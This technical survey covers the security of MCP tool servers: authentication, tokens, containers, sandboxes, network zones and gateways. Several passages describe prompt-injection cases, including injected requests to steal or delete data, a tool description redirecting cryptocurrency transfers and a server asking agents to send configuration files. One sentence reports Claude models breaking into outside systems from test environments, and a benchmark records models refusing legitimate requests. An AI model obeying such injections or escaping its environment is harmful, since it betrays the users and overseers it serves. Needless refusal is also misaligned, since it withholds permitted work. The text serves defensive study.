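These attacks work only if the attacker can reach the server, and usually only after a legitimate user has authorised it. A missing check matters much less on a local server that only its own client can contact. The study classified code without knowing how people deploy it, so the 46.4% is best read as the share of projects that would be unsafe on a shared network. Huang, Dai and colleagues looked more closely at 87 popular projects and found 8 (9%) in which an attacker might be able to run commands remotely.

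*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) gives better evidence about servers already on the internet. Of 7,973 live servers, 3,233 (40.6%) required no authentication. Anyone can call these servers, though some may offer only public information, which needs no login. In Padilla's smaller sample, the figure was 23%.

Huang, Dai and colleagues suggest that a server tie each authorisation to a session created in the protocol's opening handshake. The current version of the protocol has no handshake, so a server must instead identify the caller from the token on each request.

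### Static keys

A static key is a fixed password for a program, and it usually works until someone replaces it. A server that uses one key for everyone in effect has a shared service account.

The best-known figures on static keys come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, by the security company Astrix. Skverer (2025) reported there that 53% of servers relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. Among servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

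These figures are over a year old and describe documentation, not code. A language model read the README files (introductory instructions) of 5,205 projects. About 30% of the projects did not contain a real server. The model could not identify the type of credential in 26.4% of servers, so the true share with static keys could be well above 53%.

The 2026 survey of live servers found static keys or tokens on 29% and OAuth on 30.5%. It covered only remote servers, whereas many of Astrix's projects run locally, so the difference between the two surveys does not show that developers have moved from keys to OAuth. The surveys may also have measured different credentials. Astrix looked mainly at the keys servers use to reach other services, while the live survey tested what callers must present to the server. A server can require OAuth from its callers and still use one static key to reach its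 database.

### Leaving restraint to the model

A company could give an agent broad permissions and rely on the model to use them properly. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten real tool servers that had 122 tools for managing cloud systems, email, notes, files and code.

A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious requests, each with a plausible reason. The researchers inserted the malicious requests as prompt injections while the agent worked. The attacks included stealing data, deleting it and disrupting cloud systems. The researchers paired each ordinary request with five randomly chosen attacks, which made 500 cases for each model in each of two modes. In one mode the agent chose each step as it went, and in the other it wrote a full plan first.

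| Model | Attacks that succeeded, step by step | Attacks that succeeded, with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The overall average was 84.8%. Planning helped three of the four models, probably because an injected request stands out more when the agent already has a list of steps. The models sometimes asked for confirmation before destroying something, but were less cautious about subtler damage, such as marking unfinished tasks as done.

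These are 2025 models, and newer ones probably resist more of these attacks. Zhang and colleagues added no defences, so the result shows what can happen when the model is the only safeguard. An agent allowed only the tools in an average request would have had fewer than 5% of the 122 available. The tools needed for many of the attacks would then have been unavailable, although the team did not test this.

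*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested current models in November as agents with broad access. The agents received ordinary requests with no hidden instructions and had to work out from company records whether the person asking was allowed to have the task done.

Each of the 100 tasks has two versions with the same request. In one task, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The company's policy requires the agent to confirm that someone has verified the recipient before it opens the recipient's bank details. The recipient has passed verification in only one of the two versions. A model passes only if it completes the permitted version and does nothing unauthorised in either.

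The best model, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the pairs, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%. Gemini opened protected records too early in 34.3% of the forbidden cases, though it then always refused the forbidden action. GPT rarely opened records too early but explicitly refused or put off 31.8% of the legitimate requests. A company that checked only final decisions would miss Gemini's mistake, because Gemini has already read the bank details by the time it refuses a payment.

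The tasks were hard by design, since the researchers used earlier model runs to decide which ones to keep. They also wrote 24 new tasks and fixed them before running any model. Four models passed 65–93% of these, and all the failures were on the 12 tasks that restricted what the agent could read. Adding a checklist of the conditions to confirm raised success on those 12 from 31–86% to 97–100%.

So current models can follow an access rule very reliably when someone states which rule applies. But a company that can write such a checklist can often enforce the same rule in the tool. The bank-details tool could refuse every request until the payment system shows that the recipient has passed verification. Even a model under an attacker's control could not skip that check. A fixed list of permissions would not be enough, because the recipient's verification status can change, so the tool policy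 has to look it up on each call.

Surapani and colleagues argue that the model's judgement should serve as a first filter to reduce the number of bad calls, and that a check outside the model should make the final decision.

### Tokens from the company's identity provider

Such a check needs reliable information about the user. Most companies already have an identity provider, a service such as Okta that handles employees' logins and records their groups and roles. MCP normally requires users to log in to each server separately, which is tedious with dozens of servers and lets employees connect personal accounts to work tools by mistake.

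An optional addition to the protocol removes the separate logins. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how it works:

1. The employee logs in to the AI application through the identity provider. The application keeps a signed proof of the login.
2. When the application needs a tool server, it sends this proof to the identity provider and asks for a second document, an identity assertion.
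3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. An administrator might allow the invoice server only for the finance group. If the employee is not in that group, the process stops here.
4. The application takes the assertion to the tool server's authorisation service. In Anthropic's version, the service checks who issued and signed the assertion, which service and client it is for, and whether it has expired. It then issues an access token.
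5. The application attaches the access token to each call.

The employee logs in once and sees no further consent screens. Unlike Pinterest's system, the extension also works with outside vendors' servers if those servers support it.

The Model Context Protocol project declared the extension stable in June 2026, though the underlying standard for identity assertions was still an IETF draft in May. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. The first clients were Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, and the first servers included those of Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Supabase. In November Okta extended its agent products to companies that use other identity providers, including Ping and Oracle, according to a Japanese news report, クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026).

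Adoption is the main practical limit. The Model Context Protocol group coordinating adoption notes that the scheme is useful only when the identity provider, the client and the server's authorisation service all work together. A company with 500 servers will probably have to run the scheme alongside older logins and static keys for some time.

Central control also makes staff changes easier. When an employee moves from finance to sales, an administrator changes their group once, and the identity provider applies the new rules to every connected server. Otherwise, someone has to remember each server the employee ever authorised.

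Because approved servers connect automatically at the first login, an employee who only wants to check invoices may have an assistant that is also connected to the design files, the project tracker and a database. The token reflects the employee's groups and roles, so the extension by itself comes close to giving the agent the employee's full credentials. To apply the intersection rule, the company must also limit what each agent can do and enforce a policy at each tool.

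### How much a token permits, and for how long

A token's scope is the list of actions it permits. Scopes are often broad. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `files.read`, which does not specify which files the task needs, who may receive their contents or when the task ends. A token for the clerk's task might instead permit reading only overdue invoices, and only for 15 minutes. Newer OAuth extensions can express limits like these, but something still has to translate "remind customers about overdue invoices" into a precise list. If a model does this, an injected instruction could make the list too broad.

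Short token lifetimes reduce the damage from a stolen token and let a company withdraw access faster. According to MCP's documentation, revoking access at the identity provider takes effect immediately. This is true of new tokens, but many servers check an existing token's signature and expiry date without contacting the identity provider again. On those servers, a token issued a minute before an employee was dismissed would work until it expired. The former employee's agent could keep working for four more minutes with a five-minute token, or almost eight more hours with an eight-hour token.

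Using five-minute tokens adds little work. An agent that uses one server for eight hours would need 96 of them. Uber reports that nearly all its token exchanges take no more than 40 milliseconds, and at 40 milliseconds each, 96 exchanges would add less than four seconds in total. However, if the identity provider fails, agents with five-minute tokens lose access within minutes, sooner than agents with longer tokens.

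A token also can't limit what a local server's own code does with the files on an employee's machine. That depends on the permissions the operating system gives the server's process.

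## Running each server in a container: ToolHive and Docker's gateway

In a container, the operating system lets a program see only selected files, connections and other programs. A local tool server normally has the same access as the employee who started it, and running it in a container removes most of that access. Two open-source launchers, ToolHive and Docker's MCP Gateway, start tool servers in containers.

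### What a container restricts

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the machine's files, memory and network. Programs ask the kernel for access through system calls. On Linux, a container can combine five kinds of restriction:

- The server gets its own view of the machine. It sees only the files in its container and any folders that someone has added, or mounted. It has separate network connections and cannot see other programs.
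- A filter refuses system calls that the server does not need.
- Read-only storage stops the server from changing its own code, so an attacker who takes it over cannot leave a backdoor in its files.
- Limits on memory and processor time stop one faulty server from slowing down the rest.
- The launcher supplies passwords and keys when the server starts, so the image, the packaged copy of its software, doesn't contain them. The running server can still read them, and so can an attacker who controls it.

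Many containers lack some of these restrictions. Stacklok's *Why Kubernetes Is the Right Platform for Running MCP Servers in Production* warns that a compromised server is essentially uncontained if it runs as administrator with unrestricted privileges and writable storage.

### Containers, substitute kernels and small virtual machines

Containers on the same machine share its kernel. An attacker who exploits a kernel bug from inside one container may therefore reach all the others. Two other designs isolate the server further from the host's kernel.

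Google's gVisor adds a substitute kernel. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that this kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself, while a second program handles files. A micro-VM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the processor's hardware separates it from the host. Firecracker runs micro-VMs, and Kata Containers puts containers inside them.

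In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products, each at its default settings. They ran the same data-analysis workload in each and counted the kinds of system call that reached the host. They also took 14 system features linked to known exploits and checked how many a program inside the sandbox could reach.

| Product | Kernel the program uses | Kinds of system call reaching the host | Exploit-linked features reachable, of 14 |
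|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona (ordinary container) | The host's | 62 | 11 |
| gVisor | A substitute | 41 | 5 |
| E2B (micro-VM, Firecracker) | Its own | 13 | 7 |
| Microsandbox (micro-VM) | Its own | 25 | 11 |
| Arrakis (micro-VM) | Its own | 8 | 12 |

The last column makes micro-VMs look weaker than they are. An attacker who exploits the kernel inside a micro-VM still has to escape the virtual machine, whereas in an ordinary container the same exploit compromises the host. Daytona also ran without a system-call filter, and adding one would probably lower its score.

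Running outdated isolation software can undo the advantage of a stronger design. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that a fix was usually available when a flaw became public, but that products took from 0 to more than 471 days to adopt the new version. E2B's default for self-hosting customers had used the same Firecracker version for 399 days.

Ordinary containers add little delay. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) tested five tool servers with and without Docker containers. The containers added 89 to 321 milliseconds to startup on a Mac and 181 to 433 on Linux. After startup, common operations such as reading a file took less than a millisecond longer. On Linux, an agent making 40 calls would lose about 0.3 seconds in total if one container stayed running, but about 12 seconds if every call started a new one.

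gVisor costs more while the server is running. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection and a 20% to 40% penalty when reading files in sequence. The team considered this acceptable because the model itself took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. A server that searches thousands of documents might slow down noticeably. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so some programs that work in Docker won't run in it, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025).

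Firecracker starts a micro-VM in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). Micro-VMs need more memory than containers, but they can perform more steadily on a busy machine, which matters if an organisation puts hundreds of servers on a few machines. In a memory test with seven competing workloads, *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that ordinary containers and gVisor slowed down as the load grew, while Firecracker kept a steady speed after a slower start.

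Sandboxes can also stop legitimate work. *SideKernel* (2026) tested whether five sandboxes for coding agents supported 23 things a developer might need. Two of them passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12.

On Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines, an organisation can set the type of sandbox for each workload. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends gVisor or Kata Containers for agents that run code written by a model. It also recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a shared sandbox can carry data or an attacker's changes from one user to the next. A server that only calls one web service could reasonably run in an ordinary container with all five restrictions.

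### Starting a server with ToolHive

The company Stacklok develops ToolHive. On a laptop, it works with Docker or a similar program called Podman, and the user starts a server with `thv run`. If a server's developer has published only a software package, ToolHive can build the container itself (Pogorelec 2026, *ToolHive*).

Stacklok's *Network isolation* describes what happens at launch:

1. ToolHive selects a permission profile, a file that lists the folders and network addresses the server may use. It takes the profile the user names or, failing that, the server's default from ToolHive's registry. If there is neither, it uses a built-in profile called `network`.
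2. It creates a private network for the server with no direct route to the internet.
3. It starts a proxy for outgoing requests and a service that looks up hostnames. Both connect to the private network and to the outside. Servers that accept calls over HTTP also get a proxy for incoming requests.
4. It starts the server in its own container, with the chosen folders mounted and settings that direct web requests to the proxy.
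5. The proxy forwards requests to hosts and ports in the profile, and refuses and logs the others.

A server that ignores the proxy settings cannot connect to anything outside, because the proxy is its only route out. The proxy handles only web traffic, so a server that needs a direct connection to a database will not work until someone turns this isolation off, which also removes the list of approved addresses. This is a serious limitation because database servers often hold the most sensitive data.

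The built-in `network` profile is also weak, because it permits web requests to any outside address. If an employee runs an unfamiliar server without naming a profile, the container keeps the server away from the employee's SSH key, but the server can still send any password or document it receives to an attacker. Before version 0.30.1, ToolHive did not enforce network rules unless the user added a flag, so profiles in older copies may restrict less than they appear to.

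By default, the proxy also blocks connections to the laptop itself. A user can lift this block for a server that needs a local database, but doing so opens every port on the laptop, regardless of what the profile lists.

### A profile for one folder and one web address

Suppose a server reads overdue invoices from one folder and checks them against a payment service. Its profile could look like this, following the format in Stacklok's *File system access*:

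```json
{
  "read": ["/srv/finance/overdue"],
  "write": [],
  "network": {
    "outbound": {
      "insecure_allow_all": false,
      "allow_host": ["api.example.com"],
      "allow_port": [443]
    }
  }
}
```

The server can read the invoices but not change them, and it can contact only the payment service over port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic. Writing `.example.com` instead would allow every subdomain, including any where outsiders can publish. Folder paths must be complete, so a profile that names a folder in one employee's home directory needs editing before a colleague can use it.

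The employee, or a script from the IT department, would then start the server:

```
thv run --permission-profile /etc/toolhive/overdue.json \
  --read-only-rootfs \
  --secret payments-key,target=PAYMENTS_API_KEY \
  invoice-server
```

The second line makes the container's own files read-only. The server has three 64 MiB areas for temporary files but can't run programs from them. The third line passes in the payment key when the server starts.

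A missing path check in this server could expose the invoices and perhaps the payment key, but not the rest of the employee's files.

### The same server on a cluster

A cluster is a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together. To run a server on a cluster, an administrator writes a definition of the server, and a ToolHive program called the operator creates the server's container and a separate proxy for incoming calls.

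The permission profile does not work there. According to Stacklok's *MCPServer*, the operator still accepts the profile field for compatibility, but it has no effect. An administrator who copied a tested profile from a laptop could easily believe that the server was restricted when it wasn't. The same limits need different settings:

| Restriction | On a laptop | On a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | `read` and `write` in the profile | Storage volumes in the server's definition |
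| Web address | `allow_host` in the profile | A Kubernetes network policy |
| Read-only container files | Optional flag | On by default |
| Payment key | `--secret` when starting the server | `secrets` in the server's definition |

A standard Kubernetes network policy lists IP addresses, not names such as `api.example.com`. If the payment service's addresses change often, the organisation needs a proxy or network add-on that filters by name, possibly as part of its organisation-wide outbound rules.

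Some of the cluster's defaults are stricter than the laptop's. The operator runs each server without administrator rights, removes its special privileges and applies a system-call filter. But unless the administrator sets up a way for callers to log in, the proxy accepts every request that reaches its port. Pogorelec similarly says that ToolHive's containers work with little effort, whereas access rules and audit logs require connecting it to the company's identity and monitoring systems.

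### Producing profiles for hundreds of servers

Two members of Bühler's team wrote permission lists for 48 servers by hand, spending eight hours each. That is 20 minutes of work per server, so 500 servers would take about 167 hours. AgentBound uses a language model to write the first draft of each list.

The team began with 16 uses of AI agents from earlier research, such as filtering email, and matched each with the permissions it would need on an Android phone. They then removed permissions that make sense only on a phone and added ones that desktop programs need. The final set includes reading files, connecting to the network and running commands.

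AgentBound derives a server's permissions in two stages. First, GPT-5 mini reads the server's code and documentation and writes five separate drafts, giving a reason for each permission. GPT-5 then merges the drafts and can check them against the code. The repeated drafts mainly help remove permissions the server does not need.

Bühler and colleagues applied this to 296 of the 300 most popular servers (by GitHub stars) in the PulseMCP directory. About 83% needed outgoing network access, 80% read environment variables, 74% read files and 49% wrote files.

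The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on very few replies. The team sent lists to the developers of 96 servers, but 71 did not respond and four were still discussing the list. The figure comes from the other 21, of whom 17 accepted the list and four rejected it.

The comparison with the 48 handwritten lists is better evidence. The model and the human agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. Many of those decisions were easy, since very few servers need a camera or a microphone. A stricter measure is that 28 of the 48 lists (58%) matched exactly. Of the 29 errors, 23 were missing permissions and six were unnecessary ones. None of the developers had pointed out a missing permission, so their short confirmations may not have involved much checking. (The paper also reports that the model found 96% of the permissions needed. With 23 missing, that would mean each server needed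 about 12 permissions, which is implausible.)

Staff will usually notice a missing permission because the server fails when someone uses the feature, but an unnecessary permission causes no failure and can remain for years. At the rate in this sample, 500 servers would have about 60 unnecessary permissions. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since the team paid $99.25 for two sets of lists, or about 17 cents per list.

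These lists say that a server needs to read files or use the network, but usually not which folder or host. AgentBound asks the user to fill in and approve those details when the server runs, which brings back some of the consent prompts. An organisation could instead settle the details centrally:

1. Export the default profiles for any servers in ToolHive's registry. These already name hosts. The GitHub server's default, for example, allows only GitHub's own domains.
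2. For the other servers, have a model draft a profile from the code of the approved version, including any hosts that appear in the code.
3. Run each server in a test environment with no real data. The proxy's log shows every host it refused, and a reviewer decides whether to add it.
4. Store the profiles in version control, as Stacklok's *Custom permissions* recommends, so that a colleague can review each change.

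At an assumed five minutes per profile, reviewing 500 profiles would take about 42 hours. The reviewer is still necessary, because neither the code nor the log shows whether a server *should* contact a host. If a malicious server sends data to an attacker, both methods will list the attacker's address as a host the server needs. Bühler and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests with altered public servers because they had generated the permission lists from the harmless originals.

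Profiles also make changes in a server's behaviour easier to notice. If an updated calendar server needs to contact a new host, the connection fails until someone approves the change. Nobody has to read the new code for this check to work, but it misses updates that stay within the old permissions.

AgentBound's launcher has two weaknesses that an organisation should avoid copying. It installs the server's package before it applies the network rules, so malicious installation code could send data out first. It also converts approved hostnames into IP addresses only once, at startup. If the payment service later moves to a new address, the server stops working, and if an approved address belongs to a shared hosting company, the server can contact other sites at that address. ToolHive's proxy checks hostnames instead.

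### Flaws in the launcher

The program that launches the containers runs outside them and has the authority to create them, so a flaw in it can remove every restriction they impose. This happened with Docker's gateway, which starts tool servers as containers and passes agents' calls to them.

Docker's gateway read a label inside each server's image and used the text to build the command that started the container, without checking the text properly. Whoever made the image could therefore change the container's launch settings, give it access to the host's files and run code on the host as administrator. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) rates the severity at 8.6 out of 10. The flaw affects all versions from 0.21.0 until 0.42.2, in which Docker fixed it.

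The attack worked only if the user chose a malicious image or used a catalogue that included one. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) says the flaw was reported to Docker on 20 May and disclosed in coordination on 24 June. An organisation that allowed only reviewed images, identified by hash, would have been much less exposed. A launcher should also take security settings only from the organisation's own profile, because settings taken from an image could remove all restrictions on it.

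ToolHive had a similar but milder flaw. When a user connects to a remote server, ToolHive gets the login address from that server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026), the code that does this ran outside any container and followed whatever address the server supplied. A malicious server could make ToolHive contact internal systems, including the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. GitLab rates the severity at 4.7, and Stacklok fixed the flaw in version 0.31.0.

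Neither flaw is a good reason to stop using containers, because malicious code in a server outside a container can reach the employee's files without exploiting any flaw. But the organisation needs to be able to update the launcher on each laptop quickly, so its inventory has to record launcher versions as well as tool servers.

### Websites that reach local servers

Some local servers and gateways accept calls over HTTP on a port on the user's machine. Developers often leave out a login because they assume that only programs on the machine can connect. The user's web browser is one of those programs, and it runs code from every site the user visits.

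Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's responses. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a malicious site's hostname points first to the attacker's server and then to the user's machine. The browser treats both as the same site, so the attacker's page can send calls to a local tool server and read the results.

In April 2026, the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh demonstrated this at a conference for MCP developers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026), the attack took about three seconds in Chrome. It worked against Docker's gateway, Google's Database Toolbox, an AWS server, the official testing tool MCP Inspector and others. Docker had said in a blog post that its gateway was protected. Google had known about the flaw in its toolbox for more than 90 days without fixing it.

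The weakness was so common partly because the official software libraries for building servers did not check for it by default. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) covers versions of the TypeScript library before 1.24.0, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) covers the Python library before 1.23.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* covers the same problem in the Go library before 1.4.0, and Mondoo's *CVE-2026-35568* gives 1.0.0 as the first safe version for Java. Updating the library on a developer's computer does not protect servers already released, so each of those needs its own update.

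The simple fix is for a server to require a login and reject requests that name an unfamiliar host or come from an unfamiliar website. Google's toolbox now has a setting for approved hosts, but OSV's *CVE-2026-11624* indicates that the default remains permissive, with a warning at startup, so organisations have to enable the check themselves.

Current versions of Chrome and related browsers also help by asking the user before a site can connect to other programs on the device (ericlaw, 2023, in an update to *Web Weirdness*). This protection depends on the user refusing. In the master's thesis *Local Network Access Standard*, van Ieperen (2026) found that these prompts stop traditional DNS rebinding but work less well when an attacker controls both a website and an app on the device.

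A container does not prevent these attacks, because the request arrives through the port the server uses to receive calls, but it limits what the attacker can do next. With the invoice profile, a malicious website might read overdue invoices but could not make the server open other folders. Local servers that use standard input and output have no port for a browser to reach, unless a gateway adds one. An organisation can also avoid local servers altogether, as Cloudflare does.

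### Access that the server needs

Even a flawless sandbox has to allow the access a server needs to work. Bühler and colleagues ran 14 attacks from two public collections against AgentBound, which blocked eight completely and one in part. It did not block the other five, which did not need any forbidden file or connection.

In one of those five, the description of a server that tells the time included instructions for the model to send cryptocurrency transfers through the attacker's account. The time server did nothing unusual. The model changed the recipient when it called a different server, which had permission to make transfers. In another, an attacker could insert commands into a messaging server's database query. The server couldn't work without the database, so the sandbox had to allow the connection.

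An instruction hidden in an invoice could likewise lead the model to approve a payment through the invoice server, if the server's key to the payment service allowed it. A malicious update to the server could upload every overdue invoice to an attacker's account at the same service. ToolHive's proxy would let both requests through, because the profile lists permitted hosts, not permitted payments or accounts.

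## Network zones and outbound filters: the NSA's 2026 guidance

Writing and updating a separate list of permitted hosts for every server takes a lot of work. The NSA's May 2026 guidance suggests dividing the network into zones by the sensitivity of the data and having each server follow the rules of its zone. The organisation can then make many of the decisions about permitted hosts once for a whole group of servers.

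The NSA makes five recommendations about network boundaries:

- Put agents, servers, models and users in different trust zones. A privileged system should not accept data from a less trusted zone without checking it.
- Group tools by the class of data they handle. Tools for public data, such as weather reports, can share a zone, but tools for health or financial records need a separate one with explicit access rules.
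- Send connections to outside addresses through a filtering proxy or through data loss prevention (DLP) software, which searches traffic for sensitive content.
- Prefer a local instance of a server when it processes private data.
- Scan the network regularly for servers that are vulnerable, unauthorised, open to anyone or connected to the internet without restrictions.

An organisation can do most of this without buying anything designed for MCP. The proxies the NSA names, Squid and tinyproxy, are ordinary open-source programs.

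### Advice and binding rules

The guidance is not binding, and the NSA offers it without any guarantee. The agency wrote it for national security systems and the defence industry, though it expects others to read it. When the NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 20 May, it merely advised organisations adopting MCP to proceed with caution.

US agencies have binding rules for national security systems, the computer systems they use for military, intelligence and classified work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) requires the agencies that run these systems to follow directives from the Committee on National Security Systems. Federal technical standards apply as a minimum unless the committee decides otherwise. The director of the NSA can also issue an emergency directive to an agency in response to a substantial threat. The NSA's MCP guidance is neither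 kind of directive.

Some defence contractors must follow a stricter rule, described in ND-ISAC's *CMMC Requirement SC.L2-3.13.6*. The rule is part of the second level of the US military's cybersecurity certification. It requires a contractor's network to refuse all inbound and outbound traffic by default and allow only listed exceptions. The rule is not specific to MCP, but it would apply to a tool server on a certified system.

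### An example with 300 servers

Suppose a company has 300 tool servers and sorts them into three zones. The NSA does not prescribe exact rules, but these would fit its advice:

| Zone | Servers | Example | Inbound: who may call | Outbound: where servers may connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 180 | Exchange rates | Any employee's agent, through the gateway | Approved public sites, through the proxy; no internal systems |
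| Internal data | 90 | Code search | Agents of logged-in employees, through the gateway | Named internal systems and a few business services, through a proxy that scans content |
| Regulated data | 30 | Payroll | Agents approved for that data, acting for staff with permission | The server's own database; no internet |

Now suppose an attacker takes over the exchange-rate server.

| What the attacker tries | Result |
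|---|---|
| Sending data to the attacker's own website | The proxy refuses |
| Connecting to the payroll database | The firewall refuses |
| Attacking another server in the public zone | Fails only if the zone also blocks connections between its own servers |
| Giving an agent a false exchange rate | Works |
| Hiding instructions in a reply to an agent | Works, and the agent may follow them |
| Getting salaries from an agent | Works if the agent can also call the payroll server and follows the instructions |

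The last attack succeeds without any forbidden connection. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that an agent connected to several servers bridges the boundaries between their networks. They built a server to demonstrate a similar attack. One of its tools returned software documentation, and another accepted feedback. When an agent sent feedback, the server replied that the company's IT team also needed the full contents of its configuration files, and asked the agent to send them with the same tool. Several commercial agents from 2025 did so, though current ones would probably comply less often.

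If the exchange-rate server runs in the company's own public zone, the attacker still has to get the salaries past the outbound proxy. But if an outside vendor runs the server, the salaries leave the company as soon as the agent calls it.

The company could prevent this by using a separate agent for each zone, so that an agent with access to payroll has no connection to public-data servers. Employees could then no longer use one assistant to convert a salary into euros. A scheduled job could solve that particular problem by copying exchange rates into the regulated zone once a day.

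If the agent uses a vendor-hosted model, data from the regulated zone can also leave the company even when the zone is closed to the internet, because the agent sends the model whatever it reads. Errico and colleagues note that some industries may not be allowed to send such data to AI systems. In that case, the company would have to remove the protected fields first, run the model itself or switch off the tool.

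### Checking that the zones work

Servers can change the port they listen on, so the NSA recommends comparing each scan with earlier ones. If a scan finds four services that were not there the week before, staff can investigate those four instead of rechecking all 300. A scan will still miss local servers that communicate through standard input and output.

Staff should also try to connect from one zone to another and from each zone to the internet, because a network that is supposed to be closed may not be. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into outside systems from test environments that had internet access only because of a misconfiguration.

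### How zones reduce review

Errico and colleagues expect hand-written policies for every agent, tool and user to become impractical as deployments grow. If the company in the example has 40 kinds of agent, it would need 300 × 40 = 12,000 decisions about which agents may call which servers. With three zones, it would need 3 × 40 = 120 decisions about access, plus 300 to assign each server to a zone, for a total of 420.

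A new server in the public zone has no route to internal systems, whatever code it runs. A reviewer mainly has to confirm that it handles only public data and decide whether to approve any new outside address it needs. If this shorter check took half an hour, reviewing ten new servers would take five hours, instead of the 40 needed for full first reviews at four hours each.

However, shared rules are looser than individual ones. If each of the 180 public-data servers needs two outside addresses and none overlap, the zone's list will have 360 addresses. Every server can then contact all 360, although it needs only two. The company can set a narrower list in a server's own sandbox and use the zone's list as an upper limit, but then it has to write some individual rules again.

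A server's use can also change so that it no longer fits its zone. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that someone later uses to process information about people or assets at a location. In the public zone, the server could not open the database that holds those locations, so its developer would have to request access, which would prompt a review. However, an agent could still send the server the locations one at a time in ordinary weather queries.

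### Data that leaves through an approved address

Like ToolHive's proxy, a zone's address filter cannot distinguish a legitimate upload to an approved service from data theft through that service. The NSA recommends listing specific web addresses and access methods, which is stricter than approving a whole site. For example, a proxy could let a server download files from one project on a code-hosting site but refuse all uploads. To do this for encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt each request, so an attacker who took over the proxy could read everything that passes through it. The rule also would not work for a server that needs to upload code.

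Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects the data itself for patterns such as card numbers, passwords and confidential project names, and can then remove the data, block the request or alert staff. In March, Cloudflare added DLP for traffic through its portals, which are gateways for MCP servers (Cloudflare, 2026).

Each method stops some thefts that the other misses, and some get past both:

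| Attempted theft | Address filter | Content inspection | A more specific control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card numbers sent to an unknown site | Blocks it | Blocks it if it recognises the numbers | None needed |
| Card numbers posted on an approved code-hosting site | Allows it | Blocks it if it recognises the numbers | No uploads from servers that handle card data |
| The same numbers in an encrypted file | Allows it | Probably misses them | Refuse files the scanner cannot open |
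| A hidden copy of a normal email | Allows it | Probably allows it | Check every recipient |
| Private code published in a public repository | Allows it | Probably allows it | A credential that can write only to named private repositories |

In the `postmark-mcp` theft, the hidden copies contained the same text as the legitimate emails, so a scanner could not have told them apart by content. The only suspicious detail was the extra recipient. The GitHub problem the NSA describes is similar, because uploading source code to GitHub is normal. The company needs to control which repository receives the code, and limiting the server's credential does this more reliably than scanning the traffic.

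Content inspection is most useful for data that should never leave the organisation, such as health records or private keys, but an attacker can still disguise that data. In one attack Errico and colleagues describe, a support ticket contains instructions for the agent to collect company logs and zip them before uploading them. A scanner that cannot open the zip file would miss the logs.

Stricter scanning also blocks more legitimate work. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark for agent software, reports that content filters reduced the effects of some attacks but could reject harmless discussions of security and ordinary contact details. A company's security team would probably see such rejections often. General-purpose monitoring may instead miss too much. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026) found that a standard set of 44,236 intrusion-detection rules produced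 no useful alerts on MCP traffic, even after decryption.

### Are MCP-aware proxies ready?

The NSA also recommends checking each tool's output for injected instructions before passing it to the next tool. It says that security proxies designed for MCP may help, but that they are immature and should be used with caution, especially with sensitive data. This warning is about inspecting content, so the large numbers of calls that Uber and Snap route through gateways do not show that it was wrong.

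Caution was reasonable at the time. In March, *MCP-38* compared two such proxies with its catalogue of 38 kinds of threat and found that one covered four and the other three. Both products were therefore narrow, though these counts don't measure how well they handled the threats they covered.

More products appeared after the guidance. Palo Alto Networks' *Announcing the General Availability of Prisma AIRS AI Gateway* (2026) dates from 16 July. Nightfall AI's *Nightfall Launches MCP Gateway to Govern AI Agents Before They Act* (2026) announced a product in September that was still in early access. A few weeks after the protocol's July release, Gerstenhaber and Johnson's *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* introduced what Cloudflare labelled an experimental way to recognise and block MCP traffic. Cloudflare's portals could not yet reach servers on private networks, so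 they would not have helped with the regulated zone in the example.

The best independent evidence comes from *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), which tested seven gateways with 150 attacks hidden either in tools or in the data that tools returned. Four of the gateways show an agent every tool at once, and the other three make it search for the tools it needs. With GPT-5.4, the attacks succeeded an average of 47.2% of the time through the first group and 30.9% through the second.

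The difference came almost entirely from attacks hidden in tools. An agent that searches for tools reads fewer descriptions, so it is less likely to come across a malicious one. When the instructions were in returned data, such as a customer record, the two groups performed about equally. Zheng and colleagues explain that a gateway controls which tools reach the model but not what those tools return.

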